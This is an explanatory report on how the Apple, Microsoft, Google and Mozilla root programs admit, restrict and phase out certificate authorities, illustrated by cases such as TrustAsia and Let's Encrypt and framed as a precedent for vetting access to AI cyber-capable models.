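# The Discretionary Root Programs of Apple, Microsoft and Google as a Model for Vetting AI Cyber Defenders

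## What does a root program decide, and who is affected?

A root program is the team and the rules by which a software vendor decides which certificate authorities its products trust. A certificate authority, or CA, is an organisation that issues the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A browser accepts a certificate only if it leads back to a CA on the vendor's list, known as a root store. The four root stores that matter most on the public web belong to Apple, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Apple, Microsoft and Google each reserve the right to admit or drop a CA at their sole discretion, so neither their published criteria nor any outside review binds them. AI developers have begun to make a comparable choice about which security defenders may use models with strong cyber capabilities earlier or more widely than the public. The root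 programs are a working precedent for private companies controlling access in this way.

### How a browser checks a certificate

A browser needs a website's public key to set up an encrypted connection, but someone who controls the network in between could substitute a different key. To prevent this, a certificate binds the website's domain name to its public key and carries a CA's digital signature, which the browser can verify with the CA's own public key. The browser must also check that the CA's key is genuine. It does so by following a chain of certificates until it reaches one already stored on the device, as Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou explain in *Position Paper* (2022).

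A simple chain consists of the site's own certificate, an intermediate certificate and a root certificate. The CA signs the site's certificate with the intermediate's key, and the intermediate with the root's key. There is no higher certificate to sign the root with, so the CA signs it with the root's own key. That signature gives someone who doesn't know the CA no reason to trust the root. Longer chains add more intermediates, as *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) describes.

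When someone visits the site, the server sends the site certificate and the intermediate. The browser confirms that the site certificate covers the right domain and has not expired. It checks that certificate's signature against the intermediate's key, and the intermediate's signature against the root's key. Then it looks for the root in the root store. The signature checks are mathematical and should give the same result in any browser, but the last step depends on which roots someone chose to include in the store.

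The list matters so much because a CA can vouch for any domain, even if the website has never dealt with that CA. Purushothaman and colleagues point out that a malicious CA in the store could therefore, in theory, impersonate any site on the web. Admitting one bad CA exposes every user of the software, whichever CA their bank or hospital uses.

In the 2022 post that launched its own program, Google defined a root program as a governance structure that sets the requirements and carries out the security reviews for a root store. Besides deciding which roots to admit, a program decides which uses each root is trusted for, since the same CA may issue certificates for websites, email and signed software. It may also attach limits. In 2022, for example, Microsoft's rules allowed government CAs to authenticate websites only within their own governments' domains. The program may later remove a root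 altogether or set a phase-out date, after which newly issued certificates are not trusted but earlier ones stay valid until they expire. Google's test in its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8*, dated February 2026, is whether a CA's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it. Google judges that value mainly by how many live certificates the CA has on the internet and how often Chrome relies on them, so a small CA can have a weak case even with a spotless record.

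### Which software uses which store

Chrome uses its own root store on Windows, macOS, ChromeOS, Linux and Android. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using its own store or its own certificate-checking code on the iPhone. Safari uses Apple's store everywhere.

Microsoft's browser, Edge, used to take its root list from the operating system it ran on, and older accounts still describe it that way. Microsoft now ships its own list inside Edge on Windows and macOS, the same list that Windows uses. Edge 112 made this the default on all such devices, and Edge 115 removed the option to go back. On Android the corresponding option ended after Edge 121, which indicates that Edge has made the same move there. On iPhones and iPads, Edge uses Apple's list. A root that macOS trusts but Microsoft does not will fail in Edge on a Mac, and Safari, Edge,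 Chrome and Firefox on the same MacBook use four different lists.

Browser shares give a rough measure of each list's reach. TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare Radar's record of web requests, puts Chrome at 68.6% of human traffic from July to September 2026, Safari at 17.8%, Edge at 6.9% and Firefox at 3.65%. These are shares of requests, not people, and September's figures are provisional. Apple's mobile system accounted for 19.3% of traffic, and Chrome for about a quarter of that, so nearly five points of Chrome's share fall under Apple's store. The table includes this correction and the store sizes that Purushothaman and colleagues counted in 2022.

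| Root store | Main browsers that use it | Approximate share of human web traffic, Q3 2026 | Root certificates, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Chrome, except on iPhones and iPads | 64% | launched after the count |
| Apple | Safari; Chrome and Edge on iPhones | 23% | 159 |
| Microsoft | Edge on Windows, macOS and Android | 7% | 432 |
| Mozilla | Firefox | under 4% | 158 |

Browser traffic understates the reach of Microsoft's and Mozilla's root stores. Windows itself and other programs that run on it use Microsoft's store. The makers of the Android operating system and of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, base their stores largely on Mozilla's, so Mozilla's decisions affect software well beyond Firefox.

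Microsoft's store is larger than the others partly because it includes more government-issued roots. Purushothaman and colleagues identified 61 government-issued root certificates in Microsoft's 2022 store, compared with 11 in Apple's and 9 in Mozilla's. Only 123 of the 503 distinct roots across the three stores were in all three.

### What one missing store does to a CA

Suppose a museum buys a certificate from a small CA whose root is in the Microsoft, Mozilla and Chrome stores but not in Apple's. The museum has configured its server correctly, and every signature in the chain is valid. On a Windows laptop, the site opens normally in Edge, Chrome and Firefox. On a Mac, it opens in Chrome, but Safari shows a warning. On an iPhone, both Safari and Chrome show a warning because both use Apple's list. By the shares above, more than a fifth of the museum's traffic runs into the warning.

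If the gap were in Chrome's store, it would affect nearly two-thirds of the traffic. According to an older version of Google's help page, Chrome would show the message "Your connection is not private" with the code ERR_CERT_AUTHORITY_INVALID. Most visitors will take this to mean that the museum's site is dangerous, rather than that a browser maker and a CA disagree.

The museum can buy its next certificate from a CA that all four stores include. That is easy for the museum but ruinous for the CA it leaves, which sells acceptance by browsers its customers do not control. emSign, a CA, tells its own customers that its certificates work on a vendor's devices only if that vendor's store includes it. In the 2022 measurements, Purushothaman and colleagues examined roughly 585,000 trusted site certificates in a database of internet scans and found one that only Apple trusted, 26 that only Microsoft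 trusted and none that only Mozilla trusted. They attribute the near-total overlap to a few large CAs issuing most certificates. That may be the whole explanation, but there is still little sign that a CA could stay in business selling website certificates that only one store trusts.

At least one CA has reportedly given up for this reason. The SSL Store, a certificate retailer, wrote around 2016 that a CA had left the business because it had not got its new roots into Apple's store. The CA's existing root was due to expire in December 2017, after which its certificates would have stopped working on Apple devices. The account is brief and comes from within the industry, and it does not establish whether Apple refused the request or had not finished processing it. The difference hardly mattered to the CA, because roots expire and a long enough delay has the same effect as a refusal.

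Some CAs can operate without being accepted by every root program. Of the 133 organisations in Microsoft's store in 2022, 69 appeared in neither Apple's nor Mozilla's, and many of those were government bodies, which do not depend on winning customers as a commercial CA does. Employers can install a private root on their own machines, and both Chrome and Edge will accept it. A CA outside a store can also gain trust through cross-signing, in which a CA in the store issues a certificate for the outside CA's key, so that the chain ends at the included CA's root. Google requires a CA in its store to give at least three weeks' notice and get the program's express approval before it issues such a certificate to an owner that Chrome does not include. A CA that is refused loses access to the open market, where a CA sells to any website and the certificate has to work for any visitor.

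### The rules and records that the programs share

The vendors decide separately but work from much of the same material. The minimum rules for website certificates are the Baseline Requirements, which CAs and browser makers agree on through the CA/Browser Forum. They cover matters such as how quickly a CA must revoke a faulty certificate. Google states in its policy that no single organisation, including Google, can grant exceptions to these rules, but it can and does add its own. Each program uses the Baseline Requirements as a minimum, and meeting all of them does not entitle a CA to a place in any store.

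As a second layer, the programs expect an independent, accredited auditor, often a large accounting firm, to examine each CA against either WebTrust standards or the criteria of the European standards body ETSI. Google requires a full audit at least once every 365 days, with no gaps, from the moment a CA generates a root key until it destroys the key or the root leaves the store. Google accepts ETSI audits only "on a discretionary basis". In 2020 it explained that it preferred WebTrust because it saw greater transparency and accountability in WebTrust reports.

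According to a 2020 description in Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy Archive*, operating-system vendors, browser makers and CAs use the Common CA Database (CCADB), which Mozilla runs, to share information about the ownership, history and audits of CA certificates. Applications to have a root added, called inclusion requests, also go through the CCADB, but each program then handles them in its own way.

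CAs also file incident reports, their accounts of something that went wrong, in Bugzilla, Mozilla's public issue tracker. Google requires one for every failure to meet its policy, however slight the CA thinks the effect. On 10 July 2026, for example, the Chrome program notified Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish CA, that some intermediate certificates under its root broke a Chrome rule reserving such hierarchies for website certificates, citing six as illustrations. Firmaprofesional opened a public entry, promised a full report by 27 July and began its own review. Anyone can read the CA's account, even though Google set the rule and its staff found the breach.

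The root programs thus share most of their evidence about CAs, and most of it is public, but each vendor decides for itself which CAs to trust. Google includes or removes roots "as it deems appropriate at its sole discretion", and a CA that has satisfied the Forum, the auditors and the database still needs each vendor's approval.

### How Chrome came to have its own program

For most of its history, Chrome had no general root store of its own and used the device's, which was Microsoft's on Windows and Apple's on a Mac. Google told the CA/Browser Forum in October 2020 that this would change, and published version 1.0 of its policy that December.

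Google gave its reasons for creating its own root store in a message to Mozilla's security-policy mailing list. Chrome was replacing the operating systems' certificate-checking code with its own on every platform where it could. Apple and Microsoft enforce limits on particular CAs through their own checking code, so a browser that used their root lists without that code would lose some of the protection. Google also wanted Chrome to behave the same way on every device. It denied that the new store was a copy of Mozilla's, although at that point every root in it was also in Mozilla's. In its first policy, Google gave priority to CAs that were already widely trusted and warned that those without "a broad service to all browser users" were unlikely to be suitable.

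Google then spent nearly two years preparing. It revised the policy in June 2022 and again on 1 September, announced the launch later that month, and began switching users to the new store with Chrome 105 on Windows and macOS. In October, Google told CAs in its *Chrome Browser Update* (2022) that the program was "Open for business". The store became the default on Windows and macOS with Chrome 108, on Linux and ChromeOS with Chrome 114, and on Android with Chrome 115.

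Users were not meant to notice the change, and most probably didn't, but it gave Google more power over CAs. Previously, Chrome on Windows trusted a CA if it was in Microsoft's store. Now the CA also needs Google's approval to reach Chrome's users there. Google can reverse its decision quickly, because most copies of Chrome automatically pick up a new version of its list within about 24 hours of release.

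### Mozilla's public process

Mozilla makes the same kind of decision in public, which makes it a natural comparison for Apple, Microsoft and Google. Under Mozilla's *CA/Root Inclusion Overview*, a CA files its inclusion request in the CCADB and opens an entry in Bugzilla, where a label shows the request's stage, from first check to approval or denial. The CA must publish its audits, its operating rules and a statement of how its inclusion would benefit Firefox users. Anyone may comment during six weeks of discussion on a public mailing list, and Mozilla then allows seven more days for final objections on a second list before it decides. The arguments for and against a CA are therefore public, as is the result. Mozilla estimates that the process takes four to eight months, from the CA's preparations to the Firefox release, if the paperwork is in order and the CA answers promptly.

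In 2022 Purushothaman and colleagues judged this process relatively transparent. They found that Microsoft documented its requirements well but kept final decisions to itself, and that Apple published the least information. In its 2020 message, Google wrote that Mozilla's program had been "the gold standard" for nearly two decades. It added that Mozilla still makes the final decision, with Firefox's technical leadership settling any dispute over the store, because a decision about a root is also a decision about the product.

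## How does a certificate authority get into each store?

A CA that wants every browser to accept its certificates has to apply to each vendor separately. Chrome's procedure overlaps most with Mozilla's public one, while Apple relies on a long written questionnaire. Microsoft's procedure for new CAs has been closed since at least June 2025.

### Chrome: seven steps and a test of value

Google lists seven steps in the Chrome Root Program's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025):

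1. The CA obtains access to the CCADB.
2. It enters its root certificate there, with information about its owner, audits, policy documents and test websites.
3. It submits an inclusion request to Chrome.
4. Chrome's staff check that the file is complete and meets the minimum requirements.
5. The public discusses the request for six weeks on a CCADB mailing list.
6. Chrome's staff review the file in detail, along with other public information and the discussion itself.
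7. They decide, and tell the CA.

Most submissions have problems at the fourth step. Ryan Dickson of the Chrome program estimated in October 2025 that about 75% were incomplete or didn't meet the policy, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-15 Minutes of the Forum* (2025). Dickson put the queue at around four requests, but a short queue doesn't show that the process is quick, because it may exclude CAs that are correcting their submissions. Google usually takes requests in order of arrival, though it prioritizes some, and it doesn't guarantee a processing time. It adds approved roots to Chrome's store in updates roughly once a quarter.

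Google's minimum requirements, set out in version 1.8 of its policy, are mostly technical. The CA must have generated the root's keys within the previous five years, and an auditor must attest to how the CA generated and protected them. The root and everything beneath it must be used only for website certificates, not for email or signed software. Customers must be able to obtain and renew every type of certificate through software. To prove this, the CA keeps test certificates on public websites and renews them at least every 30 days. The CA must also describe its practices in a single policy document and complete at least one audit, preferably covering 180 days or more, before it applies.

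A new CA may therefore spend half a year operating under audit, at its own expense, before Google looks at its request. Google also applies some rules to newcomers earlier than to members. It wrote automation requirements for applicants into its policy in February 2025, while CAs already in the store have until March 2027 to comply. There is a practical case for this, since a newcomer has no Chrome-trusted customers to disrupt, but it means some current members might not qualify if they applied today.

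A CA can meet all these conditions and still fail Google's test of value against risk. Google judges a member's value largely by how much Chrome uses its certificates, but Chrome does not yet trust a newcomer's root, so a newcomer has no record of use. At the October 2025 meeting, Dean Coclin of DigiCert, a large American CA, asked how a CA with no history could demonstrate a benefit. Dickson replied that Google looks at the form applicants fill in and at their policy documents. Dickson also considers it a good sign if a new CA already does the things Google has publicly asked for, including those in its long-term roadmap, *Moving Forward, Together*.

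That answer gives a newcomer something to work towards, but it makes the test less objective than counting a member's certificates, because two reasonable reviewers could read the same policy document and disagree about whether its author is worth the risk.

Google also limits each owner to two roots, counting all brands under one legal owner together. In October 2025 its staff were still choosing between a maximum of two and four. Dickson argued that a CA has little need for many roots, because a root is just a public key, and that fewer roots give attackers fewer targets. Most owners had two or fewer, and only about 15% exceeded the threshold that Google had tested.

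An owner that already has two roots in the store can now apply only to swap one of them. Owners with more than two had to send Google a plan before 15 June 2026, naming the two they would keep and setting phase-out dates before 15 September 2027 for the rest. Google may allow extra time case by case. For a swap, the CA first uses the old root's key to sign a certificate for the new root, so that copies of Chrome with an outdated list also accept the new chain. Ninety days after the new root ships, Chrome stops accepting newly issued certificates from the old one.

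If Google publishes a new version of its policy while a request is under review, it moves the request from "Verification By Root Store" back to "CA Providing Data", and the CA must check itself against the new version and resubmit. In May 2025, Google's instructions left applicants to ask for this step themselves if their requests no longer conformed. Google published versions 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8 in February 2025, July 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, a review that lasts a year will probably go back to the applicant at least once. The rule stops Google from admitting a CA under outdated standards, but a CA cannot know on the day it files which standards it will have to meet.

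### Apple: a questionnaire and two release windows

Apple asks CAs to answer questions in writing. IdenTrust (2025), an American CA, set out these questions and its answers in November 2025. The first question is "What broad value and benefits does your CA provide Apple?" Apple is unusually frank in asking about the benefit to itself, whereas Google asks about value to Chrome's users and Microsoft asks about benefit to its customers.

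Apple's more detailed questions have less to do with its own interests. They cover how the CA reports incidents, keeps its audits and policies current, and protects personal data, and what it contributes to the CA/Browser Forum. Apple also asks how often the CA replaces its roots, how it warns customers about changes, and whether it supports ACME, a protocol that lets a server obtain certificates automatically. It also asks about linters, which are programs that check certificates for errors.

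Some of these questions have factual answers. For instance, IdenTrust replied that it runs linters on every certificate before and after signing, and that its system blocks issuance if the first check finds a fault. Other questions mainly give the CA a chance to agree with Apple. When asked how it aligns with Apple's privacy policy, IdenTrust wrote that its approach "mirrors Apple's principle" of collecting only necessary data. Apple learns little from such an answer, since few applicants would write anything else.

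Apple wants CAs to give their longer answers as links to documents they host. IdenTrust's document is on its public website, although the pages are marked "Commercial in Confidence". Outsiders can therefore read IdenTrust's answers, but not Apple's assessment of them.

Apple gave CAs a better idea of its preferences in March 2026. Dustin Hollenback, the program's new head, described several "positive indicators", according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026). In its slides for the meeting, Apple (2026) called them "positive signals". Apple likes to see existing members replace roots that serve several purposes with roots that serve one. It wants all applicants to show that they intend to keep few roots, and to write policy documents that measurably meet the requirements. Hollenback complained that many CAs state that they comply with the Baseline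 Requirements without explaining how.

Unlike Google, Apple sets no fixed limit on the number of roots. Hollenback said that a CA could reasonably replace one root that serves five purposes with five separate ones, but that Apple would ask why anyone needed three website roots that looked the same. IdenTrust, for example, plans to replace two multi-purpose roots with nine single-purpose ones: two each for websites, email, timestamps and identifying clients, and one for signed software. Only the two website roots could go into Chrome's store, where they would reach the limit. Apple could take all nine, but might well ask why most purposes need a separate root for each of the two main types of key.

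These signals are guidance, and a CA that shows all of them is still not entitled to admission. Hollenback added that Apple could describe its criteria in more detail in a future document, as other programs do.

An approved root then waits for one of two main release windows a year. For the spring release, Apple makes its final decisions by the end of January, and its operating systems generally receive the new roots around March. For the autumn release, the deadline is the end of June and the roots arrive around September. Hollenback told the March meeting that a root Apple would probably have approved had recently missed a window narrowly and now had to wait for the next one. A root that is ready on 1 February instead of 31 January reaches users about six months later, even though the evidence about the CA is the same.

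Even the published months are approximate. *Certificate Trust Store on iPhone, iPad, Mac*, a thread on Apple's user forum, matches versions of the store to versions of the operating systems. The store's version numbers look like dates. If they are, iOS 26 through at least iOS 26.3.1 used a store from 20 August 2025, and iOS 26.5 uses one from 1 April 2026. If the thread is right, the spring 2026 change reached users somewhat later than March.

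Apple has retired the policy page on its website and now keeps the authoritative text and the application procedure on GitHub, which preserves each revision. In a draft presented in March 2026, Apple proposed admitting only single-purpose roots and raising their minimum key size. The draft would also require CAs, from July 2027, to write their policies in a standard machine-readable format, which should help Apple review them consistently.

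The draft would also require a CA to hold a Detailed Controls Report, a fuller account of what its auditor examined, and to give it to Apple within 30 days if asked. Hollenback said that Apple did not intend CAs to publish the report.

Outsiders also know little about how many CAs have requests pending with Apple. At the October 2025 meeting, Apple's staff called pending inclusion requests their current priority, but the minutes give no figure. Mozilla publishes its queue by stage. Wilson (2026), in *Mozilla News*, counted 30 requests in March 2026, of which 10 were waiting for information from the CA and 15 were at the stage where Mozilla checks that information.

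### Microsoft: a procedure closed to new CAs

Microsoft has a detailed procedure for new CAs, but it states at the top of its application page that the program "is not accepting new CAs". In 2015, the corresponding page directed CAs to a required application form (Microsoft, 2015). The current page has no form, but Microsoft promises to link to one when the program reopens.

A CA emails its application to Microsoft, which reviews applications in the order it receives them. Microsoft may ask for more documents, and it judges whether admitting the CA would benefit its customers. It also vets the CA and its related businesses, examining the applicant's management and operations, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), and any state ownership. State ownership matters more to Microsoft than to most vendors because its store already contains many government CAs.

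Microsoft then comments on the CA's policy documents and may ask for revisions. If it is satisfied, it grants preliminary approval and sets a deadline for the remaining work, which includes the audits if the CA has not yet had them. After final approval, the CA signs Microsoft's contract, and Microsoft schedules the CA's root for an update. Microsoft charges no fee.

This order can save an applicant money compared with Chrome's, because a CA that fails the vetting may not yet have paid for an audit. A commercial CA that has issued certificates for less than 90 days can start with a readiness audit, which examines its systems at a single point in time. Microsoft then requires another audit within 90 days of the first certificate.

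Outsiders also see less of Microsoft's process because of the order of its steps. Microsoft's instructions say to create a new CA's CCADB entry after the contract, whereas a Chrome applicant must be in the database before it can apply. Microsoft tells a CA by email that it has been turned down, and the public may never learn that the CA applied. This may be changing, as the CCADB's operators were planning in June 2025 to add inclusion requests for Microsoft to the database.

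Microsoft had already stopped accepting new CAs by 10 June 2025, when its representative confirmed at a meeting that it was taking new roots only from existing CAs, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *2025-06-10 Minutes of the Forum Toronto F2F* (2025). The representative called reopening a top priority but had no timeline, and suggested there might be one at the next meeting. At that meeting, in October, Microsoft confirmed that it was still not accepting new CAs. The closure notice was still on its application page in March 2026.

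Microsoft gives no start date or reason for the closure in its notice. It is rewriting its rules, and *Microsoft Face to Face 67 Presentation* (Goodley, 2026) lays out a five-phase plan that runs to the second half of 2027. The rewrite could explain the closure, but Microsoft has not said so, and the plan includes no date for admitting new CAs.

Existing members can still add new roots. At the March 2026 meeting, Microsoft's representative explained that the company treats a new root from a member it already trusts as a "root rollover", or replacement. Microsoft has already vetted such a member and has a contract with it. A commercial member also does not need the audits required of new applicants for the additional root, as long as the audits of its existing roots are up to date.

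Microsoft has little choice but to accept replacement roots from existing members, though it accepts none from newcomers, however good their audits. Roots expire, and if members could not replace them, the websites that use their certificates would eventually stop working on Windows. Microsoft's plans will also increase the demand for replacements. Goodley proposed that from July 2026 new roots should last no more than ten years and never reuse an old key, and that websites, email and signed software should each have a separate root. A member that now has one root for all three purposes would need three new ones.

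This favors existing members more than Chrome's rules do. Chrome sets tougher conditions for newcomers, but they can try to meet them. Microsoft is keeping CAs out without having judged them, so they cannot get in by improving.

Once a CA is approved, Microsoft has more frequent opportunities to release the CA's root than Apple does. Microsoft says it may add roots every month except December, but in practice it uses only some of those dates. Its release page lists three deployment notices for 2023 and four for 2024.

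### TrustAsia's applications

The experience of TrustAsia, a private company in Shanghai, shows what outsiders can learn about this process. TrustAsia first applied to Mozilla in early 2021, and the history of that request is public in Mozilla's Bugzilla entry *Add TrustAsia root certificates*. When Mozilla asked for newer audits, TrustAsia replied that the reports were finished but that CPA Canada, the accounting body behind the WebTrust audit scheme, had not yet issued its seals. In 2022 TrustAsia submitted two new roots. Public discussion followed in July and August 2023, and Mozilla added the new roots to Firefox late that year.

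The process took more than two and a half years. Anyone who reads Mozilla's entry can see some of the reasons, including the wait for the seals and the change of roots, but the entry also has long gaps in which neither side posted an explanation.

TrustAsia intended those two roots for websites, email and signed software, which made them ineligible for Chrome. Since September 2022, Google has accepted new roots only if they serve websites alone. In May 2024, TrustAsia generated a set of single-purpose roots and published a report on how it had created and protected the keys (TrustAsia, 2024), which is the kind of evidence Google requires. TrustAsia then asked Mozilla to add two roots for websites and two for email in a new Mozilla entry, *Add TrustAsia Dedicated Roots*.

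The CCADB (2025) opened a six-week public discussion of TrustAsia's four roots on 21 April 2025. The announcement gave the company's address, the purpose of each root, the auditor's name and the periods the audits covered. It reported no incidents at TrustAsia in the previous two years and described the company's ownership only as "Private Corporation". Nobody objected, which may mean that TrustAsia's file was sound or that few people had looked at it closely, but the record does not show which.

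Mozilla and Chrome both acted soon after the discussion ended. On 4 June, Wilson (2025) announced in *Approval of TrustAsia's root inclusion request* that Mozilla intended to approve the roots, and allowed seven days for final objections. The one person who replied pointed out that the links in the message all led to the same certificate, and Wilson posted the correct links.

On 24 June Clements (2025), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Chrome Root Store Inclusion Application Decision*, reported that Chrome had completed a detailed review and would add TrustAsia roots in its next update, around 28 July. The message is only a few lines long and doesn't explain what value or risks Google saw when it weighed one against the other and accepted TrustAsia. Mozilla's notice was no more informative on this point, although Mozilla conducts much of its review in Bugzilla, where outsiders can read its questions.

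Much less is documented about Apple and Microsoft. In an update dated 10 January 2026, Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, listed TrustAsia's main website root as trusted by Chrome and Mozilla, but not by Apple or Microsoft. Microsoft's store probably lacks the root because its program was closed to new CAs. Microsoft would have counted TrustAsia as new, since in April 2025 TrustAsia's existing public roots were only in Mozilla's store.

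TrustAsia's absence from Apple's store is harder to interpret. TrustAsia may not have applied, Apple may have refused, or the request may have been among those still pending in October 2025. The announcement of the public discussion referred only to "one or more" root programs, so it doesn't show whether Apple's was among them.

A CA that applies now should leave a clearer record. In February 2026, *Updates to the CCADB Root Inclusion Public Discussion Process* (Wilson, 2026) introduced a public report for each request. The report lists the stores the CA has applied to, the status of each application, and the statements of value the CA wrote for them. When a mailing list subscriber pointed out that a live web page can change, Wilson agreed to attach a fixed copy to each announcement. Wilson also asked whether future announcements should include more about who owns and controls a CA, which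 was the main gap in TrustAsia's announcement. With such a report, an outsider could probably have told whether TrustAsia had applied to Apple, but not why Apple had or had not accepted it.

TrustAsia can reach Apple and Windows users through a cross-signature. Tencent Cloud, a Chinese cloud provider, describes a certificate chain in which Certum, a Polish CA, signs TrustAsia's root with a much older root of its own. Tencent lists that older root as compatible with Apple systems from iOS 3 and with Windows from XP onwards. A website that uses this chain should therefore open on an iPhone even though Apple has not admitted TrustAsia to its store.

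The arrangement leaves TrustAsia dependent on another CA, Certum, whose root expires at the end of 2029. Such arrangements may also become harder to make. In its March 2026 draft, Apple proposed a rule, similar to Google's, that would require members of its program to get Apple's approval before signing for any CA that a third party operates.

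## By what steps can a program withdraw trust?

Each vendor can also withdraw trust from a CA, even one that has never issued a faulty certificate. Some withdrawals follow a failure, while others remove old or idle roots whose owners have done nothing wrong. A vendor can immediately reject every certificate under a root, or reject only new ones and let existing ones expire.

### Grounds for removal

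The most obvious ground for withdrawing trust is a security incident. Microsoft's *Security Incident Response Requirements* count as incidents the compromise of a private key, a wrongly issued certificate, a physical failure at the CA's premises (including a failure of the data centre's air conditioning), and any other issue that Microsoft thinks casts doubt on the CA's integrity. The CA must notify Microsoft within 24 hours of discovering an incident, then send updates every 24 hours until it has fixed the problem, unless Microsoft sets a different interval. In slides for a June 2025 meeting, Microsoft (2025) warned CAs that failing to notify it could itself lead to removal. These terms come from Microsoft's Learn website, but Microsoft moved its official requirements to GitHub in October 2025, and the details may have changed since.

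Google pays particular attention to how a CA behaves after something goes wrong. It requires incident reports to be "detailed, candid, timely, and transparent", and cares most whether others can learn from them and whether the CA addresses the problems they identify. Google probably wouldn't remove a CA over a single weak report, but it could over a series of them. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google's 2025 explanation of why it would stop trusting two CAs by default, called for "meaningful and demonstrable change" after failures.

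A sale can also put a CA's place in a root program at risk. Google tells CAs not to assume that trust is transferable. Where the law allows, CAs must give Google at least 30 days' notice of a change of control, and Google may make the new owner apply again. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* ask for 120 days' notice before a CA transfers a root or an intermediate beneath it. Without such rules, a buyer with no track record could acquire the power to vouch for any website.

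Google also removes roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. It is phasing this limit in, starting with the oldest keys. It scheduled roots with keys from 2006 and 2007 for removal around 15 April 2026, and those with keys from 2008 and 2009 for a year later. A root may stay longer if its owner applied for a replacement at least a year before the removal date.

Finally, Google may decide that a root's value no longer exceeds its risk. In March 2025, Google told CAs that an unused root fails this test. It counts a root as unused if the CA issues only test certificates from it, or if Chrome hardly ever relies on it. Google had already contacted several owners about removing such roots, and it invited others to volunteer theirs. Chrome's users get nothing from trusting an unused root, but anyone who stole its key could impersonate any website.

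### How small a breach can be

Since 15 June 2026, Google has required each CA's main policy document to state explicitly that the CA adheres to the latest versions of Chrome's policy and the CCADB's. Google published this rule 130 days before it took effect. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit CA that issues free certificates, missed the deadline. In *Let's Encrypt* (2026), a Bugzilla entry, the CA's representative aaron reported that staff had known about the requirement and tracked it in their public document repository, but had not made the edit. They published a corrected document on 13 August, 59 days late.

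The preliminary report mentions no faulty certificate and no risk to any website, but Let's Encrypt had to file it because Google's reporting rule makes no exception for minor breaches. Let's Encrypt promised a full report by 24 August. Its compliance software had picked up a similar report from Google's own CA, Google Trust Services, about its own breach of the same rule.

Under the written rules, a CA could lose its place over a missing sentence. Google states that failing to meet its minimum requirements "may result" in removal, though it always considers the wider context first. Microsoft's Learn page is stricter. If Microsoft finds that a CA does not comply with its technical requirements, it "will exclude that CA from the Program". Nothing in the Let's Encrypt entry suggests that Google considered removal, which would have disrupted a huge number of websites over one sentence. But when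 the rules are this detailed, almost every CA will eventually break one, and whether it keeps its place then depends on the vendor responding proportionately.

Google also responded with restraint to a more substantial breach in the same month. SECOM, a Japanese CA, had cross-signed one of its newer roots, which made Chrome trust intermediates run by another organisation, JPRS, without Google's approval (SECOM, 2026). Google told SECOM that it considered this a violation and asked for the missing notification form and a public incident report.

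Firmaprofesional, the Spanish CA that Google notified in July 2026, had a different outcome. Its breach also involved no faulty website certificate. Seven intermediates under its root were not reserved for websites, but none had ever issued a website certificate. However, Google had specified in advance that this breach would lead to a phase-out. In *Firmaprofesional* (2026), clopez, reporting for the CA, acknowledged that it had twice confirmed to Google it intended to comply and had left three other Google messages unanswered. Firmaprofesional accepted the phase-out and decided not to seek an exemption or a replacement root.

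### What each method does to existing certificates

Microsoft has the most varied set of tools, partly because Windows checks signed software and documents as well as websites. Microsoft describes five:

- **Removal** takes the root off the trusted list, so every certificate under it stops working. A user can still install the root by hand.
- **EKU Removal** withdraws trust for one purpose, such as email, and leaves the others alone. An EKU, or extended key usage, is a label for a purpose that a certificate may serve.
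- **Disable** ends trust in every certificate under the root, but Windows continues to accept digital signatures with a timestamp from before the disable date.
- **NotBefore** rejects only certificates issued after a chosen date. Microsoft can apply it to a whole root or to a single purpose.
- **Disallow** puts a certificate on a separate list of blocked certificates, and a user cannot restore trust by installing it by hand. Microsoft can also block certificates that were never in its store.

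The exception under Disable means that software a company signed and timestamped while its CA was in good standing can still pass Windows' checks years later. The exception doesn't help websites, because they must prove their identity on every visit, so for them Disable works much like Removal.

Chrome's phase-out resembles NotBefore but uses a date from a public certificate log. Before issuing a certificate, a CA submits a preliminary version to the log, which returns a signed timestamp. The website presents this timestamp to the browser along with the certificate. To phase out a root, Google adds a limit called SCTNotAfter to the root's entry in Chrome's store. If a certificate's timestamp is on or before the limit, Chrome accepts the certificate until it expires. If the timestamp is later, Chrome rejects the certificate. Google removes the root once none of the accepted certificates are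 live.

The log's timestamp is harder to falsify than a certificate's start date, which the CA writes itself. A CA facing a cut-off could be tempted to backdate new certificates. Microsoft's setting is called "not before", the same name as the certificate's start date field, and if Windows relies on that field, Microsoft's cut-off is easier to evade.

CAs don't always use these words precisely. DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) told customers that Chrome would "remove" three of DigiCert's roots on 1 July 2026 because they served several purposes. It also said that website certificates issued before that date would remain trusted until they expired, so the change is a phase-out.

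Apple can also limit distrust to particular purposes. *Apple Extends Entrust Distrust to S/MIME and VMC*, a podcast by the rival CA Sectigo, discusses a notice in which Apple extended its distrust of Entrust to two previously unaffected kinds of certificate: those for email and those that let a company display its logo beside its emails. This is comparable to Microsoft's EKU Removal, although the presenter was relying on a reading of the notice and had asked contacts at Apple to confirm it. Apple's slides from March 2026 describe how it adds roots but do not list the ways it can restrict or remove them.

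### Two certificates on either side of the date

Suppose Google phases out a root with a cutoff of 23:59:59 UTC on 30 September 2026, the same cutoff it announced for Firmaprofesional. An intermediate CA under that root issues a 90-day certificate to a museum on 29 September and another to a library on 1 October. Both certificates pass every mathematical check.

On 2 October, the museum's site opens normally in Chrome because its certificate's log timestamp is earlier than the limit, while the library's site shows a warning. The museum has until its certificate expires on 28 December to get one from another CA. The library needs a different certificate immediately, although it bought its current one only two days after the museum did.

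The table shows what would happen if a vendor applied each method on 30 September instead, assuming the visitor's software has received the change.

| Method | Museum's certificate, 29 September | Library's certificate, 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome phase-out | Works until 28 December | Warning |
| Microsoft NotBefore | Works until 28 December | Warning |
| Microsoft Disable | Warning | Warning |
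| Microsoft Removal | Warning, unless the user installs the root | Warning, unless the user installs the root |
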